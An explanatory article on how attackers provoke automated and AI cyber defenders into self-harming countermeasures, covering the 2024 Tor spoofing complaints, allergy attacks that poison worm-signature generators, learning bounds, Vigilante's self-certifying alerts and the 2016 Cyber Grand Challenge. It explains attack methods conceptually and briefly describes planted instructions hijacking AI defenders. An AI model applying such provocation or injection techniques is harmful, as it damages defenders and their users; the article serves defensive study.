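# How attackers can provoke AI defenders into harmful countermeasures

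## How an attack can make a defender harm itself

People and programs defend a computer system by changing something, such as blocking an address, closing an account, or replacing a faulty program with a corrected one. Every such change does some harm, and an attacker who can predict the change may attack in order to cause that harm. The problem is older than modern AI. In the 2000s, researchers trained automatic worm filters to block normal traffic. The problem matters more now that AI systems can write a new defence during an attack.

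### The 2024 attack on Tor

Tor is a network that hides who is communicating with whom on the internet by passing encrypted traffic through a chain of volunteer-run servers called relays. A small group of other servers, the directory authorities, keeps the list of available relays. On 20 October 2024, the directory authorities began to receive complaints that they were scanning strangers' machines for open ports, which is how intruders look for a way in. The Tor Project's community team lead, gus, explained in *Defending the Tor network* (2024) that somebody was sending out connection requests with the addresses of Tor servers in place of the sender's own, a technique called spoofing.

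The forgery works because the internet delivers a packet by its destination address, and not every network checks the return address. Any reply goes to the machine whose address was forged, so the sender learns nothing from it. That makes forged requests useless for real scanning, but a good way to get someone else blamed. The packets reached networks whose monitoring software treats a stray connection request as an attempted break-in. Automatic complaints then went to the companies hosting the servers whose addresses had been forged, including OVH and Hetzner. Some hosts asked their customers for an explanation, and others suspended the server. The forger mostly used the addresses of non-exit relays, which pass traffic only within Tor and so had no reason to contact these networks. The aim, as far as gus could tell, was to get Tor's addresses onto blocklists.

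Very little evidence was enough to trigger a complaint. The Tor Project's *Dir auths getting abuse complaints about port 22 scanning*, a public ticket on the problem, mentions a complaint that listed roughly one connection every several hours, to addresses where nothing answered. One relay operator, replying to gus's mailing-list post *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* (2024), had just received a complaint about nine attempts in two days. A post on the mailing list of NANOG, a forum for network operators, blamed a previously unknown company that automatically complained to the owner of the source address whenever its network received even one such packet, without checking whether the address was forged.

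Accounts of the damage differ. According to gus, the attack took a few relays offline for a while and did not affect Tor's users. It did cause relay operators a good deal of stress, and some still had suspended accounts on 8 November. The mailing-list thread includes heavier losses. One operator, Marie, lost ten rented servers at the host IONOS at once and had two back by early November. About ten more servers at IONOS went offline at the same time. Marie was unsure of the cause, since a batch of thirteen one-euro servers may have looked like abuse even without the attack. Another operator's host closed a relay without warning. Nobody in the thread had a full count, and most relay operators do not seem to read the list, so "a few" may be too low.

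Tor volunteers, the organisation InterSecLab and the security company GreyNoise traced the packets to their origin, which went offline on 7 November. Roger Dingledine, one of Tor's founders, warned in the thread that complaints would keep arriving for some days while hosts worked through their backlog. He also thought somebody might try again, because the attack needs only one hosting provider that lets its customers send packets under any return address. The Tor Project did not name the attacker, which annoyed several people who commented on the forum copy of gus's post. One of them reported signs of forged traffic even on a relay that had started after the announcement.

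This attack deliberately provoked routine responses, so it needed a defender that was predictable but not necessarily intelligent. Form letters, blocklists and suspensions for abuse all existed long before October 2024, and nobody wrote a new defence for this attack.

### Provocation and its neighbours

A countermeasure is anything a defender does to stop an attack, such as blocking traffic, changing a setting or patching a program. A provoked response is a countermeasure that the attacker wants the defender to take because it harms the defender. The Tor case stretches this definition a little, because hosting companies did much of the defending and Tor's volunteers suffered most of the harm. But the volunteers were the hosts' customers, and a host that disconnects an innocent customer damages the service it is trying to protect.

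Autoimmune failure is the broader term for harm that a defence does to the system it protects, whether or not an attacker provoked it. It often results from a false positive, which is a legitimate event that the defence treats as an attack. But an attacker can also provoke a defence with a small, real attack if the usual response does far more harm than the attack would have.

The source of the response also matters. A playbook is a set of responses that the defender prepared and checked before any attack. The defender writes a synthesized response during the attack, so it can fit an attack that no playbook covers, but it has had much less verification (the checks a countermeasure must pass before anyone uses it).

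Provocation is easy to confuse with evasion, but an attacker who evades wants no response at all. This attacker shapes the attack to match none of the defender's signatures, the patterns a filter uses to recognize and block attacks. The obvious remedy for evasion is a more sensitive filter, but such a filter is usually easier to provoke.

AI defenders can also be hijacked by planted instructions. The attacker hides text in something the AI reads, such as a log entry, and the AI follows it as if its operator had written it. Provocation is different because the defender still pursues its owner's goals by its owner's rules, but does damage because someone has arranged the real or apparent facts so that a harmful step looks right. An AI that never obeyed outside text would be safe from planted instructions but still open to provocation. It would still have to draw conclusions from telemetry (the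 logs, measurements and request traces by which a system reports its own state), and an attacker can influence much of that without giving any instructions.

A defender can also harm itself by mistake, without any attacker provoking it. For example, a botched update can crash the machines it should protect. Such accidents show how much damage an attacker could aim to provoke.

A harmful countermeasure can cause disruption by cutting off legitimate users or stopping a service, as happened with the suspended relays. It can create a new weakness. A patch, which is a change to a program meant to remove a weakness, may introduce another, and a hasty change of settings may leave a system open to attack. A countermeasure can also use up the defender's limited staff hours, computing time, money and customer patience. Relay operators had to investigate and answer complaints, while the attacker needed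 almost no resources to send each forged packet.

The word "autoimmune" comes from diseases in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue. Allergy is arguably a closer match for Tor, because pollen does little harm and the reaction to it does the damage, just as a single connection request does little harm to the server that receives it. Unlike pollen, however, an attacker can probe a defence, learn what triggers it and choose the most damaging moment to do so. Comparing the response to a disease also suggests a malfunction, but a provoked defence may be working as its designers intended.

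### When a response is worth the risk

Suppose a defender sees signs of an attack and puts the probability that the attack is real at p. "Real" means that the attack would do the damage that the response is supposed to prevent, so a staged attack does not count. Let L be the loss that a response averts when the attack is real, and H the harm that a needless response does. Responding gains L with probability p and costs H with probability 1 − p. On average it pays when

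pL > (1 − p)H.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p(L + H) > H, and so the rule is to act when

p > H/(H + L).

With L = 100 and H = 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 5%. The defender should then act on fairly weak suspicion and accept that most of its responses will be unnecessary.

But H depends on the target, and the attacker picks the target. If the attacker finds a system where the harm from a needless response is 80, the threshold there should be 80/180, or about 44%. A defender that fixed its threshold at 5%, based on typical harm, will still act there at a suspicion of 10%. On an ordinary system, acting at that level is sensible because the average gain is 10 and the average harm is 4.5. On the system the attacker chose, the average gain is still 10, but the average harm is 72.

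If anything, the formula sets the threshold too low, because L is defined with any damage from a justified response already subtracted. Blocking all traffic to a busy website does damage whether or not the attack is real. If the response causes H in both cases and L counts only the loss prevented, the condition becomes pL > H, and the threshold for the chosen target rises from 44% to 80%.

Designers of autonomous defences have described the same trade-off. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, a NATO research group (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) designed a software agent to fight malware on military vehicles largely without human help. They conceded that the agent might "break" the friendly computer, and wanted this risk weighed against the death and destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did not act. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous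 Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, extended the argument beyond the battlefield and observed that any technology may cause unintended harm. The argument seems right for accidents, but it seems to understate the risk from provocation. Accidents happen more or less at random, so the average H is a fair guide to them. A provoker looks for the highest H available, which can be very high in proposals for automatic shields that protect whole societies.

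The attacker can also influence p. By Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a real attack by the ratio of how often it appears when the attack is real to how often it appears when there is no real attack. If an alarm goes off in 90% of real attacks and 1% of quiet periods, the ratio is 90, and the alarm raises p from 1% to about 48%. But if anyone can set off the alarm with almost no effort, and somebody does so in half of the periods without a real attack, the ratio drops to about 1.8. The alarm then raises p from 1% to only 1.8%, so it no longer clears even the 5% threshold, although it would have justified a drastic response before.

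A defender's own policy affects how common forgeries are, so their rarity in the past is not a good reason to keep trusting an alarm as much as before. Attackers don't have much reason to forge a stray packet while everyone ignores stray packets. Once hosts start suspending servers in response to them, forging becomes worth the effort and the old statistics no longer apply.

Ignoring evidence that is easy to fake is also risky, because real attacks leave such evidence too. The defender needs to combine it with evidence that is harder to fake. For the networks that complained about Tor, a completed connection would have been much better evidence than a request for one, since completing it normally requires the sender to receive the reply, and the reply to a forged packet goes elsewhere. In software repair, the stronger evidence is a proof of vulnerability, an input that triggers a weakness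 in a program. The defender can check it by running the program on that input.

### What testing misses

A defender that decides to act still has to make sure that the countermeasure itself is sound. Suppose a new patch contains a fault that shows up in a share q of cases, and the defender runs n independent tests on cases drawn from ordinary use. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − q. All of them miss it with probability

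(1 − q)^n.

If a fault appears in 1 case out of 10,000, a run of 10,000 tests has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 tests, or fifty minutes at ten tests a second. Defenders can test a playbook for fifty minutes, or even fifty days, before an attack begins, but they have to test a synthesized response during the attack.

More time would not solve the harder problem, which is a fault that only the attacker can trigger, with an input no ordinary user would send. In that case q is zero in every case the tests draw on, so the chance of missing the fault is 100% for any number of tests n. A staged rollout, which applies a change to a small part of a system first and widens it only if nothing breaks, would miss the fault too. Ordinary traffic will not trigger it, and the attacker can wait until the change is everywhere. To find such a fault before the attacker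 uses it, somebody has to search for bad inputs on purpose.

### Why defenders still want fast responses

All of this seems to favour slow responses that a person approves. Defenders are pushing towards faster ones, and their reasons are good.

In 2023, Kott gave several reasons for letting AI defenders act without waiting for a human. There are too few human experts for the number of systems that need protection, and one will rarely be in a self-driving car when someone attacks it. Malware can cut or fake the link to a remote security centre, which keeps outside help from reaching the system. Some attacks, such as one on the controls of a car at speed, leave seconds or less to respond. Kott also doubted that a human supervisor should step in during an attack. There is too much data and events are too short for a person to follow, so Kott thought that intervening would more likely do harm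 than good, and that people do better to set the agent's goals and limits beforehand and adjust them afterwards.

Evidence from late 2026 has strengthened the argument from speed. Microsoft's annual security report, dated 1 October and summarised by Coker (2026) in *Microsoft*, found that AI had cut the steps after the first break-in from days to minutes. In these steps, intruders look for passwords, move from machine to machine and copy data out. None of the methods were new. Microsoft urged defenders to invest in their own AI to keep pace, and its summary of the report (Microsoft, 2026) advised security teams to prepare for attackers and defenders who both operate increasingly "at machine speed". Microsoft sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but a reviewer who comes in the next morning is too late to stop an intruder who needs only minutes.

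On 24 November, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed much of the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", software intended for testing a client's defences that lets AI agents carry out break-ins. These frameworks work faster and search more exhaustively than human attackers who lack such tools, and they cost little to run. Meanwhile, *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) described how Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies under attack and found that the incident response firms, which clean up after break-ins, had no capacity left.

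The NCSC eventually wants "blue" AI agents to detect and contain break-ins automatically in real time, Futurescot reported, but it does not think they are ready. David Chismon, one of its chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because ideas for autonomous defence are not yet mature enough to rely on. The agency also says that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, which weakens the argument for rushing. An organisation that closes a forgotten account today needs no split-second response to the intruder who would have used it, and it can do the work without an attacker choosing the moment. The case for machine speed is strongest after a break-in, when the intruder must be contained within minutes.

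Speed also changes how a defender decides. Kott's agent is supposed to weigh the risks and benefits of each plan before it acts, but when time is short it may have to fall back on simple "if this, then that" rules. A provoker would much rather face those rules, and can trigger them by making an attack look urgent. The NCSC notes that current attack frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. They are also widely available, so a provoker could probably use them to set off a defence without meaning to break in.

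## Automatic worm filters that were taught to block normal traffic

Worms created a demand for defences that act at machine speed before AI agents existed. A worm is a program that copies itself from one vulnerable machine to the next without a person's help. In 2003, the Slammer worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *Dark Application Communities* (Locasto, Stavrou and Keromytis, 2006) cited a study which concluded that defenders had three minutes to contain a worm. Nobody could write a filter by hand that fast. According to *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005), experts studied recordings of a new worm's traffic and typically published a signature hours or days after its release.

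Several research groups therefore built signature generators, programs that write signatures without human help. Nobody read these signatures before they began to block traffic.

### How Polygraph writes a signature

The first signature generators, including Honeycomb, Autograph and EarlyBird, looked for one long string of bytes that all copies of a worm shared. A worm could defeat them by re-encoding itself each time it spread. But Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen known software vulnerabilities and found that nearly every attack on them had to contain some fixed bytes, such as words that the protocol requires or the memory address to which the attack diverts the program. Innocent traffic may contain any one of these short strings but rarely contains all of them, so Polygraph builds each signature from several.

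First, a monitor, usually at the edge of a network, collects traffic and reassembles each connection. A classifier then puts the connection into a suspicious pool or an innocuous pool. Newsome and colleagues left the classifier's design to others but assumed it would make mistakes. It could be as crude as flagging anyone who scans for open ports.

Polygraph then extracts every string of at least two bytes that appears in several of the suspicious samples (at least three, in the experiments) and ignores the rest of their content. The simplest kind of signature is the set of strings that all the samples share, and a connection matches if it contains them all. A stricter kind also requires the strings to appear in a fixed order. A third kind gives each string a score and blocks a connection if the total exceeds a threshold.

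When the pool holds several worms and some innocent traffic, no single signature fits all the samples. Polygraph then starts with each sample in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose joint signature would match the least innocent traffic. It stops when any further merger would produce a signature that matches too much innocent traffic. Each group with enough samples yields a signature, and a filter at the edge of the network can then drop every connection that matches it.

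Polygraph worked well against worms that were not designed to confuse it. One test used a disguised attack on the Apache web server. The longest string shared by all samples was the name and version of the web protocol, and blocking it would have stopped 92.5% of legitimate traffic. Polygraph's unordered set of strings matched about three of 125,301 ordinary connections (0.0024%), and the ordered version matched about one. Both caught every copy of the worm and could be built from three samples.

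Newsome and colleagues also listed ways to attack Polygraph, but only ones that would help a worm get past the filter, not ones that would make it block normal traffic from the network's own users.

### The allergy attack

*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes an attack that induces a signature generator to write signatures matching normal traffic, so that the filter blocks legitimate users. The attack requires only that the classifier flag the attacker's traffic as suspicious and that the generator extract strings from it that also appear in legitimate requests.

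Suppose a small online shop uses an automatic filter generator. It treats a sender as suspicious after several attempts to reach unused addresses on the shop's network, and it blocks any string of ten or more characters that appears in at least three requests from suspicious senders. An attacker rents three machines and has each one make enough of these attempts to be treated as suspicious, then request the shop's payment page as a customer would. All three requests contain that page's web address, so the generator publishes a filter that drops every request containing it. None of the attacker's requests was harmful in itself, but customers can now only browse, and they can't pay until someone finds and deletes the filter.

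Chung and Mok attacked Autograph this way. Autograph flags senders after too many failed connections, then publishes the most common blocks of text in their later traffic as signatures. Chung and Mok used two machines to target three pages on their computer science department's website. To make the test harder, they first gave Autograph a list of strings it must never block, covering requests for those three pages and five related ones. The list did not help much because Autograph divides traffic into blocks at points that depend on the content, so a fragment of a listed request could produce a new block that straddled two listed ones. For every workable combination of settings, at least eight of ten rounds produced a harmful signature. Many of these signatures would have blocked all requests from Internet Explorer, far more than the attacker in this scenario wanted.

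Researchers provoked this response in a laboratory, and no users lost access to anything. They gave Autograph only recorded traffic from their own two machines, so the experiment left out the other worms and scans it would detect on a real network. They expected that about twenty machines would produce enough traffic to outweigh that activity, but they did not test this.

The other evidence in the 2006 paper is a theoretical analysis of eight more systems. Honeycomb and EarlyBird appeared vulnerable to much the same attack. Another generator blocked fragments of program code instead of text, so an attacker could not use it to block access to a web page, but might use it to stop people from downloading patches or worm removal tools.

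More surprisingly, accurate detection was not enough. A system called FLIPS reliably recognises when an attacker is injecting code into a web server. It then searches recent odd-looking requests for the one most similar to the injected code and uses that request as the signature. An attacker can send a real attack together with a decoy that consists mostly of a legitimate request, and FLIPS will pick the decoy. FLIPS measures similarity as

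2C/(S₁ + S₂),

where S₁ and S₂ are the lengths of the two texts and C is the length of the longest string they share. In Chung and Mok's example, a legitimate request of 475 bytes sits whole inside a decoy of 575 bytes. It scores 950/1,050, or about 0.90, which is well above the level at which FLIPS blocks a request.

Chung and Mok traced the weakness to what they called "semantic-free" signature generation, which extracts what the samples have in common without working out which parts make the attack succeed. Their diagnosis seems right and could apply to any system that learns what to block from examples of attacks, including filters on AI models. They found the weakness even easier to exploit when detection is unreliable, or when a system flags traffic for one property and blocks it for another. In the shop, the system flagged traffic for failed connections but blocked it for containing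 the payment page's web address.

### Checking signatures against normal traffic

An obvious defense is to store past normal traffic and reject any signature that matches too much of it. Polygraph used its innocuous pool this way, as did Hamsa, a later signature generator. For example, if 4% of an online shop's stored requests are for the payment page and the limit is 1%, the generator rejects any signature that would block all requests for that page.

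In 2006, Chung and Mok dismissed this check mainly as too slow, noting that Polygraph could take almost ten minutes to produce its signatures. This objection was weak because the time went on grouping samples, which means trying a signature for every pair (300 pairs for 25 samples), and Newsome and colleagues had not optimised their code. *Advanced Allergy Attacks* (Chung and Mok, 2007) made a much better argument, which holds even if the check takes no time.

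They first needed a measure of the damage when a filter blocks only part of a website. They adapted PageRank, Google's method for ranking pages by following links. An imaginary visitor starts on the front page. On each page, the visitor follows a random link with probability 0.85 and otherwise leaves. The *broken link probability* is the chance that the visitor clicks on a link to a blocked page before leaving:

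broken link probability = sum of 0.85 × R(q)/L(q) over all links from a reachable page q to a blocked page.

Here R(q) is the expected number of visits to page q while the filter is active, and L(q) is the number of links on that page. If the front page has ten links and one leads to a blocked page, the first click alone contributes 0.85 × 1/10, or 8.5%. The measure reflects how often visitors hit a blocked page, but not how much harm the block does. Few visitors reach a shop's payment page, so blocking it would score low even though it would stop all sales.

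The "type II" allergy attack, one of the two new attacks, targets traffic that is not yet among the stored requests. If the shop will open a sale next Friday on a page with "spring-sale" in its address, a filter for that string matches none of the stored requests and passes the check, but on Friday it blocks the sale page. CNN's website had a similar weakness because its page addresses contained the date. Chung and Mok mapped the site's links twice a day from 16 February to 9 March 2007. Before a given date, a filter for that date had a broken link probability of at most about 1.5 in a million, which would pass even the strictest limit in use. On the day itself, the probability was over 6% by 9 a.m., and on the worst day it reached 20% by noon.

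The attack gets stronger as the store gets older. If the store is a week old, the attacker can make the generator block all seven dates since then, and 25% to 30% of visits to CNN run into a blocked page at once. Amazon's site put a time in a cookie, a small piece of data the browser sends back with each request, and replaced it every week. With a store more than a week old, seven filters would have blocked practically every page on Amazon.

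Defenders had a good reason to keep an old store, though, because an attacker planning to release a worm can first send harmless traffic that resembles it. If that traffic gets into the store, the worm's signature will seem to match normal traffic and the check will reject the signature. Newsome and colleagues had therefore suggested using traffic about a month old. Hamsa's designers preferred to sample a longer period, but that still underrepresents strings that have only recently become common in normal traffic. A string that appears in 20% of today's requests and in none from the previous 30 days is in only about 0.65% of the whole store, so it passes a 1% limit.

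The other attack, called "type III", needs no knowledge of the future. The attacker gets the generator to write many filters, each blocking too little traffic to fail the check. If each of the shop's product pages accounts for 0.4% of requests, fifty filters for fifty pages block 20% of requests, and all fifty pass. On CNN, the first fifty filters produced a broken link probability above 25%, and a hundred filters raised it to about 60%.

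Google's site gave each user a cookie with a random-looking identifier of sixteen hexadecimal digits. The first two digits have 16 × 16 = 256 possible values, so each value should appear in about 0.39% of cookies. Chung and Mok collected cookies in batches of 100,000 and found each value in 0.33% to 0.47% of them. A filter for any one value passes the check, but 256 filters, one for each value, block almost everybody. An attacker could also target particular searches. In early 2007, searches for Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton each made up less than 0.01% of all searches, so a filter could have blocked searches for one presidential candidate while staying far below the limit.

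This attack depends on normal traffic being varied and on the defender tolerating some false positives. The defender can hardly set the limit on false positives at zero, because stored traffic always contains oddities. In one study, 0.007% of the stored traffic matched the fixed bytes of the worm that the researchers wanted to stop. Lowering the limit still helps a good deal in some cases. With a limit of 0.01%, even a thousand filters would cause less than a 2% chance of a dead end on CNN. But a lower limit also means that an attacker can make the defender reject a real worm's signature by slipping much less traffic into the store.

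Defenders could also limit the total traffic that all active filters match, instead of judging each filter alone. This would cap the damage from many small filters. But the attacker could use up the limit and leave no room for a real worm's signature. Filters for future traffic would also still pass.

Chung and Mok tested these attacks on Polygraph and on their own version of Hamsa, using simulated visitors to CNN and real Google cookies. The results came close to their predictions, and the filters blocked every Google cookie in the test. However, Chung and Mok put their samples straight into the suspicious pool, so they assumed that an attacker can get traffic classified as suspicious. The attack also took longer against Polygraph's scoring method, needing nearly a hundred rounds to block all the chosen CNN pages, or about sixteen hours at one round every ten minutes. Somebody would probably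 have complained by then, and Chung and Mok agreed that a person could easily spot the date filters once users reported broken links. They argued that a filter generator loses its purpose if a person has to check its work. That goes a bit too far, since a person can delete a bad filter later without slowing the initial response to a worm, although users go without service until then.

### Attacks that keep a good signature from forming

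Other researchers attacked the same generators to help worms evade detection. Perdisci and colleagues showed in 2006 that an attacker could keep Polygraph from finding an accurate signature for a worm by mixing specially made harmless connections into its suspicious pool. This technique, noise injection, works only if the classifier mistakes the harmless connections for attacks. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) then showed in *Paragraph* that Polygraph can be defeated even when every suspicious sample really is a worm, because the worm's author decides what most of each sample contains. For example, the author can include the same irrelevant strings in all the early copies, so that the strings become part of the signature. Later copies that leave out one of those strings then get through.

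These attacks are mostly evasion, since the worm does the damage. But some of the attacks in *Paragraph* also resemble provocation, because they produce signatures with many false positives. The defender must either use such a signature and harm its own users, or discard it and have no way to stop the worm. Chung and Mok pointed out that an attacker could also combine the two kinds of attack, since most measures against one make the other easier.

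### How many mistakes an attacker can force

Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that there is a limit to how much a cleverer signature generator can achieve. The results above left this open because they concern particular systems, and a cleverer generator might have escaped them.

In their model, the correct signature consists of n strings, and a connection is malicious if it contains all of them. For each of these strings the attacker prepares decoys, so that the generator faces r equally plausible candidates for each position. There are then rⁿ possible signatures. The generator judges connections one at a time and learns after each one whether it was right. Venkataraman and colleagues proved that an attacker can force any generator that does not use randomness to make at least

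n log₂ r

mistakes. With n = 4 and r = 16, there are 65,536 possible signatures and the attacker can force 16 mistakes.

The attacker sends a connection containing every candidate for three of the positions but only half of the candidates for the fourth. The connection is malicious if the right string for the fourth position is in that half, which the generator cannot yet determine. Either classification can therefore be wrong, and learning the correct one rules out only half of the remaining signatures. Going from 65,536 signatures to one takes 16 halvings. A generator that makes random choices can avoid at most half of these mistakes on average.

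The position is much worse for a generator that must avoid one kind of error altogether. If it may never block a harmless connection, it has to let through everything it is not sure about, and the attacker can get n(r − 1) malicious connections past it, or 60 in the example. If it may never miss an attack, it has to block everything that any remaining signature would match. The attacker can then send harmless connections that each match just one wrong signature, and force

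rⁿ − 1

false positives, or 65,535. A defender who refuses to accept any missed attacks is therefore extremely easy to provoke.

However, the false positives in this theorem are connections that the attacker made up. Blocking them harms nobody unless real users send something similar, so the 65,535 false positives are not a count of lost customers. Venkataraman and colleagues also considered a generator that only has to classify attacks and regularly occurring harmless traffic correctly. The bound then depends on d, the largest share of the signature's strings that appear together in normal traffic. For a common class of algorithms, it falls to the logarithm of r to the base 1/d. If d is one half, the 16 forced mistakes in the example become 4. Pattern-based generators may therefore work quite well against attacks that look very different from ordinary traffic.

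Some of the assumptions favour the defender: no sample has the wrong label, the correct signature never changes, and the generator learns from every mistake. Without these conditions, the generator might never settle on the right signature. The model also assumes that the attacker can find convincing decoys for every string, which Venkataraman and colleagues thought likely for generators that rely on traffic statistics but did not prove for all of them. It leaves out how long each correction takes. At ten minutes per correction, sixteen mistakes would last two hours and forty minutes, while the Slammer worm took ten minutes to spread. The theorems do not cover a defender that examines the vulnerable program instead of looking for patterns in traffic.

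### Alerts that prove themselves

Vigilante is a defence of that kind, and the only system in Chung and Mok's 2006 analysis that they judged not vulnerable to allergy attacks. Its designers presented it in 2005, and *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2008) describes it at greater length. Some machines act as detectors, running ordinary server programs with added instrumentation that detects when data from the network is about to take control of the program. A detector that catches such an attack broadcasts a self-certifying alert to other machines.

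The alert names the vulnerable program and the kind of weakness. It includes the messages that trigger the weakness and the position of the bytes in them that let an attacker take control. It proves that the program is vulnerable, so the receiving machine does not have to trust the sender.

To check the alert, the machine starts its own copy of the program in an isolated sandbox, where it can do no harm. If the alert claims that an attacker can choose where the program jumps next, the machine replaces the bytes at the stated position in the messages with the address of a harmless test routine, then replays the messages. If the test routine runs, the messages do let their sender control the program. Otherwise, the machine discards the alert.

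A false alarm fails this check because the sender cannot fake a result that depends on the receiver's own program. An ordinary request for the shop's payment page will not make the server jump to the test routine, no matter how many machines report that it will. The forged packets in the attack on Tor were not checked in this way.

Costa said that checking an alert takes few resources, but even a false alert makes every machine that receives it run a replay. A true alert contains most of a working attack. Locasto and colleagues pointed to a proposal for attackers to listen for alerts like Vigilante's and automatically turn them into worms. They also suggested that attackers could distract warning systems from the real attack by making the defences on machines they already control issue signatures for unimportant weaknesses. They reported no experiments on either idea.

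Even after checking the alert, the machine can still write a harmful filter. The alert proves only that one particular set of messages can take over the program, but the filter blocks every message that meets its conditions, including messages nobody has sent yet. It is harmless only if none of those messages is legitimate. In FLIPS, the attack that triggers the filter is real, but the filter also blocks ordinary customers.

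Vigilante deals with this in a separate step. The machine traces the replayed message through the program and records the conditions it had to meet to reach the weakness. The filter blocks messages that meet those conditions, so it does not block a message just for containing a string that happened to appear in the attack. Chung and Mok's confidence in Vigilante rested largely on this step, but they did not test it.

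Even this kind of filter involves a choice about how many of the recorded conditions to include. A filter that includes all of them is very unlikely to block a legitimate message, but a worm may escape it by changing a small detail that the attack doesn't depend on. Dropping conditions catches more variants of the worm but may also block customers. Suppose attackers can exploit a weakness in the shop's server with a delivery address of more than 200 characters. A detector sends out an alert with a 300-character example, and every machine confirms it. A filter that blocks addresses over 200 characters stops the attack. A filter that blocks addresses over 100 characters also stops it, but turns away customers with long addresses. Both filters fit the same accurate alert, so replaying it would not show which one is safe to use.

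## The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge and the cost of patching too readily

A filter leaves the faulty program running behind it, so defenders would usually rather repair the program itself. In 2016, the US military research agency DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge to test whether machines could do that without human help. Seven automatic systems broke into each other's programs and patched their own. One of them, Mechanical Phish, patched almost everything and would probably have scored higher if it had patched nothing. There is no sign that anyone provoked those needless patches. But DARPA published the scoring data, which can be used to estimate how many points the patches lost and how much an attacker could have gained by provoking them.

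The final ran in Las Vegas on 4 August for 96 rounds, or about nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, an archive of the event. The teams that built the systems could only watch. The organisers introduced 82 programs, up to 15 at a time, and gave every system identical copies. Each program was a small network service with a deliberate weakness, and ran on a very simple operating system made for the contest. The later AI Cyber Challenge, which *SoK* (2026) calls the contest's "spiritual successor", used open-source software instead.

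### How the rules penalised patches

The organisers Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explained the scoring. For each program in each round, a team's score was proportional to

availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program lost some of its functions or needed over 5% more memory or processor time than the original. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation started at 1 and rose by a sixth for each of the six rivals whose copy the team broke into. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) calculated that a team that did nothing earned 200 points for a program that nobody broke into and 100 for one that somebody did. The most a team could earn was 400.

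Submitting a patch set availability to 0 for one round, so the team earned nothing from that program. On a program that nobody was breaking into, this lost the team at least 200 points, while a break-in usually lost it 100 points a round. Even a perfect patch therefore had to prevent more than two rounds of break-ins to gain points overall. Rivals could also use the round to download the patch and look for mistakes in it. Price and colleagues wanted to imitate services for which downtime is very expensive, and to stop teams from relying on constant patching. The penalty was harsh for an outage of about five minutes, and a contest with a smaller one would have rewarded patching more.

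### Why Mechanical Phish patched everything

Mechanical Phish was the work of Shellphish, a hacking team from the University of California, Santa Barbara, whose members spent an average of just under three months on it. It came third and won $750,000. Team Shellphish (2017), in *Cyber Grand Shellphish*, described four patching strategies that the team had considered:

- **Never patch.** This avoids downtime and the risk of breaking a program.
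- **Patch when exploited.** This would be ideal, but the team found it very hard to tell whether an attack had worked. A crash does not necessarily mean a break-in, and replaying recorded traffic to find out was difficult.
- **Patch after attacking.** The system waits until it has used its own attack on a program, then patches its own copy because rivals may quickly steal the attack.
- **Always patch.** This makes sense if rivals will break into most programs anyway.

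Shellphish chose to always patch. In the qualifying round, systems had crashed about 70% of the programs, and the team assumed that rivals would exploit a similar share in the final. Its own success rate on DARPA's sample programs seemed to confirm the figure. A crash had been enough in the qualifying round, but an attack in the final had to take control of the program or extract secret data from it. Rivals did that for only 20 of the 82 programs, or 24%.

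*Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), a later account by members of the team, gives a different reason. The team was undecided until a few hours before the final, then chose to always patch because its patches seemed effective and barely slowed the programs. Both reasons may have contributed, and both relied on pre-final figures that turned out to be too optimistic.

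### What went wrong with the patches

Mechanical Phish produced patches for 78 of the 82 programs. The patches added general protections instead of repairing a particular weakness, so the system could patch a program without finding a flaw in it. In earlier tests, fewer than 2% of patches had broken a program or slowed it too much. Shellphish therefore dropped thorough testing and only checked that a patched program did not crash on a few short inputs. In the final, Mechanical Phish had to withdraw 17 patches (22%), 10 because they broke the program and 7 because they slowed it. A timing bug also made it submit some patches more than once. It lost about 17,000 points from the rounds its programs spent offline.

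The winning system, ForAllSecure's Mayhem, was more careful and patched only 10 programs. Its co-creator, Brumley (2018), writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that it wrote its own tests for each program and replayed them on every patch. If a patch added more than 5% overhead, leaving the flaw unpatched could be better unless someone seemed to be attacking the program.

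Patching did give Mechanical Phish some protection. Rivals broke into 12 of its programs, fewer than for any other team. But the second-placed system, Xandra, suffered fewer successful attacks in total (61 against 68), and Team Shellphish suspected that Xandra patched only when it detected a break-in. According to the abstract of *Xandra*, the system ranked first in security and second in availability.

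Mechanical Phish lost the most points in an episode that began in round 39, when it patched one program and the measured performance of all its other patched programs collapsed. It restored the original whenever a patched program's performance fell below a threshold, so it withdrew every patch. Each withdrawal took the program offline for another round and removed its protection. Mechanical Phish scored 3,808 points over rounds 40 to 42, whereas a system that did nothing would have scored 8,700 by fuzyll's calculation. The difference is nearly two thirds of the gap between Shellphish and second place.

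Shellphish blamed the organisers' measurements and heard of similar trouble from two other teams. Price and colleagues described what seems to be the same problem, without naming the team, and called it self-inflicted because one program used so much processor time that it slowed the others on the same machine. On either explanation, Mechanical Phish withdrew good patches because of a problem the patches had not caused, and no attacker had provoked it to do so.

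### What if it had patched less?

After the contest, Shellphish recalculated its score under other strategies.

| Strategy | Score | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Always patch (actual result) | 254,452 | Third |
| Never patch | 267,065 | Second |
| Patch after attacking | 271,506 | First |
| Do nothing at all, not even attack | 255,678 | Third |

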